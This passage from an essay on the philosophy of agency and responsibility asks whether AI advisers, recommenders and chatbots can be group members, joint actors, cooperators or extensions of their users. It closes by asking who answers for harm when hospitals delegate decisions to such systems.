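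The hospital passes the test more easily, because its policies and committees keep it pursuing the same aims for decades even as its staff change. The recommender may help the hospital form its beliefs, as the hospital's archive does, without being a member of any group.

Some organisations may nonetheless come to have AI agents as members. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argues that such a group isn't automatically open to blame. We don't think a dog is guilty of dirtying a carpet, because it can't understand moral matters. A company can understand them through its people, but Storrs-Fox thinks it is culpable for an action only if it could apply that understanding to that action. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent book routine operations, and the only people who review the bookings meet twice a year. Plenty of people at the hospital understand why harming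 a patient matters, but none of them can apply that understanding to today's booking. The hospital might then not be to blame for the operation, though it could still be to blame for setting things up this way.

In 2018, the philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed a looser arrangement for self-driving cars and military robots. On his account of collaborative agency, the machine pursues a goal in a limited domain, while people set the goal, supervise the machine and can stop it. The people remain responsible, much as an adult would who planned a burglary and had a child climb through the window.

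With an adviser, the supervisor also carries out the decision, so she supervises only the advice. This description fits a doctor who asks for a ranking, checks it and sends it back when a test result is missing. It doesn't fit the video recommender, because the viewer didn't set its goal and can't change it. Even the managers of the short-video service couldn't reliably steer their recommender. So whether Nyholm's account applies depends on how much control the supervisor has.

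### Acting jointly

Two people carrying a sofa downstairs act together without becoming a group agent. On a common account that draws on Bratman's work, they share a goal, each intends to contribute to it, and each knows what the other is trying to do.

Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, think philosophers usually make joint action too demanding. Davidson held that nobody can have a belief or desire without having many related ones. To intend to pour a cup of coffee, for example, a person must believe that coffee is a liquid and that liquids pour. Strasser and Wilby object that infants and some animals take part in joint actions without such an elaborate set of beliefs and desires. They propose a minimal, asymmetric kind of joint action, in which the machine must meet fewer conditions than the human.

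To explain the machine's part, they recommend the "AI-stance". It lies between Dennett's intentional stance and treating the machine as a device that simply does what its makers designed it to do. Someone who takes the AI-stance assumes that the machine is fully rational about means but can't evaluate ends. A route planner, for example, can find the fastest way to the airport but can't consider whether the trip is worth making.

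Bratman requires both participants in a joint action to intend the end they are working towards. If two people make hollandaise sauce together but one of them is doing it at gunpoint, they aren't truly collaborating. Strasser and Wilby themselves doubt that any existing machine can intend an end. They infer that people and machines interact socially in a new way, but one could equally infer that the two don't act jointly.

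The AI-stance doesn't settle which of these conclusions is right, because Strasser and Wilby recommend it only for machines already taking part in a social interaction. We would first have to know whether a doctor who requests a ranking is interacting socially with the program or just using it. The route planner perfectly fits the description of expertise about means and silence about ends, yet few drivers would say that they and the planner drove to the airport together. The stance also fits chatbots less well than it once did, since they can question a user's ends, if not their own.

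Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, offer a stricter analysis. They call something an agent if it takes over some control of a situation by processing information, so a programmed toy car is an agent and a wind-up toy isn't. They then distinguish four ways in which people and machines might interact:

| Form | Goal | Machine's range of behaviour | Kind of partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
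| Coordination | Separate | Designed by people | Trivial |
| Collaboration | Shared, set by people | Fully foreseen by people | Weak |
| Cooperation | Shared, set by people | Not fully foreseen | Weak |
| Social partnership | May be shared or separate | Not the deciding factor | Strong |

A virus scanner coordinates with its user when it pauses because she needs the computer's memory. Schmidt and Loidolt illustrate cooperation with an imagined solar-powered rover on an unknown planet. The rover keeps driving through the shade, and when scientists try to steer it into the sun, it warns them that their route is worse. Months later, the scientists discover energy fields that would have drained the rover on the sunlit ground. Although the rover finds the safer route, only the scientists understand what the discovery means.

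Schmidt and Loidolt also expect a cooperating machine to interpret the person's actions as efforts towards the shared goal, so unforeseen behaviour alone doesn't make an adviser a cooperator. A recommender that learned from past cases may produce a ranking that nobody expected, but it usually doesn't track what the doctor is trying to do. The basic collision warning likewise chimes whether or not the driver has seen the danger. A version that follows her eyes and stays silent when she has seen the danger comes much closer to collaborating with her. The video recommender tracks its viewer closely, but if its makers trained it to maximise viewing time and she wants to be asleep by eleven, the two don't share a goal and at most coordinate.

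The case for cooperation is strongest for the chatbot. It writes replies that nobody planned, and when the woman mentions lifting boxes, it treats the remark as part of her attempt to find out whether she needs a doctor.

The woman's exchange with the chatbot falls short of social partnership because the awareness isn't mutual. Schmidt and Loidolt require that participants be conscious, that they can perceive each other as conscious, and that they can treat each other as more than a means. We can see that something is missing without settling whether the chatbot is conscious. If the woman leaves mid-sentence while she and her sister are working out what to do about the chest pain, she owes her sister an explanation, but she owes the chatbot none if she closes the app mid-sentence. The chatbot also receives no information about whether she called the taxi unless she returns to the conversation.

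Schmidt and Loidolt may set the standard for strict partnership too high. They conclude that only human-like agents can meet it, yet they also say that people can partner with working animals. If a shepherd and a dog can be partners, a partner doesn't have to be human-like. The case against the chatbot then rests mainly on consciousness, which is much harder to check. They concede that a machine could in principle qualify.

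A machine can take part in their weaker kinds of partnership and still be a tool. They say even the imaginary rover remains a tool that serves human purposes. So the chatbot can be both a tool and a cooperating agent in their broad sense.

### Making the adviser part of the user

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind. In their best-known example, a man with memory loss relies on a notebook much as other people rely on memory. Noller's *Extended human agency* (2024) applies a similar idea to action. Noller thinks AI extends human purposes, which enter it through the data people produce and the algorithms they design, and that it is a mistake to picture it as another subject facing us or as a mere object. On this view, someone who uses translation software to write to her landlord is still the one writing to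 him. Noller holds that people are ultimately responsible because the purposes come from them, and rejects the idea of sharing responsibility with machines.

An AI system can extend the purposes of someone other than its user, just as a tool can serve someone else's purposes. Noller accepts that improper use of AI can restrict human agency, but Noller's account still needs a way to tell whose agency a system is extending. With a video recommender, for example, "human purposes" includes both the viewer's purposes and the platform's.

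External advice also fits the idea of extension badly. A doctor who remembers that a patient is allergic to penicillin doesn't normally consider whether to believe her memory, but when she reads that the program ranks surgery first, she can consider whether to believe the ranking. While she is weighing it, the ranking is evidence, like a note from a colleague.

Habitual use can make an adviser part of a person's own thinking. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and follows it without question unless something seems wrong. She is very good at getting around the city with the app but could hardly navigate without it. The paper distinguishes an extended agent, which is one person with a device built into her thinking, from a collective made up of a person and a machine. On this view, the driver isn't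 collaborating with her app, because the app isn't an agent.

In *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, Naeem and Hauser (2024) imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of a blind user, Saira. At first the words overwhelm her, and she has to pause to work out from them what the room is like. After a year she no longer notices the words and is simply aware of a door ahead. If advice is defined as a separate message, EarSpeak began as an adviser and became something closer to a sense, though the device hadn't changed.

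A doctor who has relied on a treatment recommender for years might look at its ranking and see a patient who needs surgery, without thinking about the program. The program's mistakes would then become her own. Naeem and Hauser think such reliance can still be responsible if her way of using the program is reliable and she would notice if it stopped being so, which they call epistemic integration. She might do this by learning how the program works, or by using it so often, alongside her other knowledge, that a bad result strikes her as odd.

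Their example is a cardiologist whose surgical AI suggests cutting an important vein. This contradicts everything she knows about that vein, so she stops and suspects the AI. A layperson has less knowledge to check an answer against. If Faiza asks a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy, she will doubt that they get it from sunlight, because she knows the deep sea is dark, but she may well believe that they eat certain rocks. Much like Faiza, the woman with chest tightness could catch an absurd answer but not a dangerous one that sounds plausible.

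Naeem and Hauser therefore recommend that expert systems be used by experts, and that designers make failures obvious. A device that shuts down at the first sign of trouble may be safer than one that keeps giving unreliable answers. But if doctors lose skills by depending on AI, as some of the evidence suggests, the cardiologist's successor may not know enough about the vein to notice an error.

Successful integration would also leave the question of agency open. Telakivi and colleagues distinguish devices that help their users from devices that take over. Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD, wears a smartwatch that detects an approaching anxiety attack and reminds him to take calming steps. He already wants to treat his teammates well, and the watch makes that easier. Reko's AI assistant, by contrast, plans his day, drafts his messages and tells him which tasks to drop, until he feels that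 his choices come from the device rather than from him.

Whether a device helps a person or controls them, the thinking can be described as done by the person and the device together. Yet it seems natural to count a helpful device as part of the agent and a controlling one as an outside force. Telakivi and colleagues defend this distinction by starting from the capacities that make someone a moral agent, such as choosing freely and deliberating about what is right. On their view, a device is part of the agent if it helps provide those capacities.

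A sceptic can reply that Ilari is one agent with a good watch, and that counting the watch as part of him adds nothing. Telakivi and colleagues come close to conceding this when they report the view that the main questions about responsibility and autonomy stay the same whether a device is part of a person or only influences her. Counting the device as part of the person may even be unfair to users. If the app is part of the taxi driver, its wrong turn counts as hers, even though the company may have changed the app overnight.

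### Delegation and the person who answers

*From Assistants to Agents*, a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, examines how institutions delegate tasks rather than where the boundaries of the person lie. Its author explains in Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the Paper* that AI systems rarely act in isolation. Human decisions, institutional goals, technical design and supervision enable and limit their apparent initiative. The article calls this "co-agency". A companion piece, Springer Nature Communities' *From Fear to Framework*, lists four questions about any such arrangement: who starts the action, what decisions people delegate, who can intervene, and who remains answerable.

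Suppose two hospitals use the same treatment recommender:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | A doctor requests a ranking | The program selects a patient and drafts a booking |
| Decision scope | Which treatment to discuss first | Which operation to perform, and when |
| Oversight | The doctor reviews the ranking with the patient | The booking stands unless a doctor objects within an hour |
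| Responsibility | The doctor who signs | Nobody in particular |

The comparison reveals a danger that we couldn't find by examining the program alone. But it doesn't show that the program is a co-agent, since one could ask the same four questions about a pharmacy system that reorders drugs when stocks run low. Hipólito (2026) argues that authority remains with the people and institutions who can act, correct and justify, and that the label "Agentic AI" obscures their choices. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* likewise traces ethical failures to human design choices and poor arrangements for accountability. On either view, the second hospital's problem is the one-hour rule, which somebody at the hospital chose.

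Critics of shared agency also worry that it spreads responsibility so thinly that no one answers for the result. But two people who push a stranger's car off a cliff can each be fully to blame. In practice, though, people may treat blame as a fixed amount to divide. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham asked participants to judge stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In one of their studies, blaming one party more went with blaming the other less, whether that party was a human or a machine. If people judge real cases the same way, blaming a machine may reduce the blame on a person who could have made amends.

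*A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency* raises the problem of decisions after which no recognisable human can apologise, explain or repair the harm. A patient who has the wrong operation at the second hospital could easily end up in this position. The doctor may truthfully say that she never saw the booking, the manager that any doctor could have objected, and the developer that the hospital chose the one-hour limit.

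List's work on groups suggests a remedy. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but no one was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible, in addition to anyone who carried out, authorised or designed what went wrong. The second hospital could likewise answer to the patient by apologising, paying compensation and abolishing the one-hour rule, because it has money, policies and people who speak for it. The doctor and her recommender have none of these as a pair, so calling the pair an agent would give the patient nobody new to turn to.
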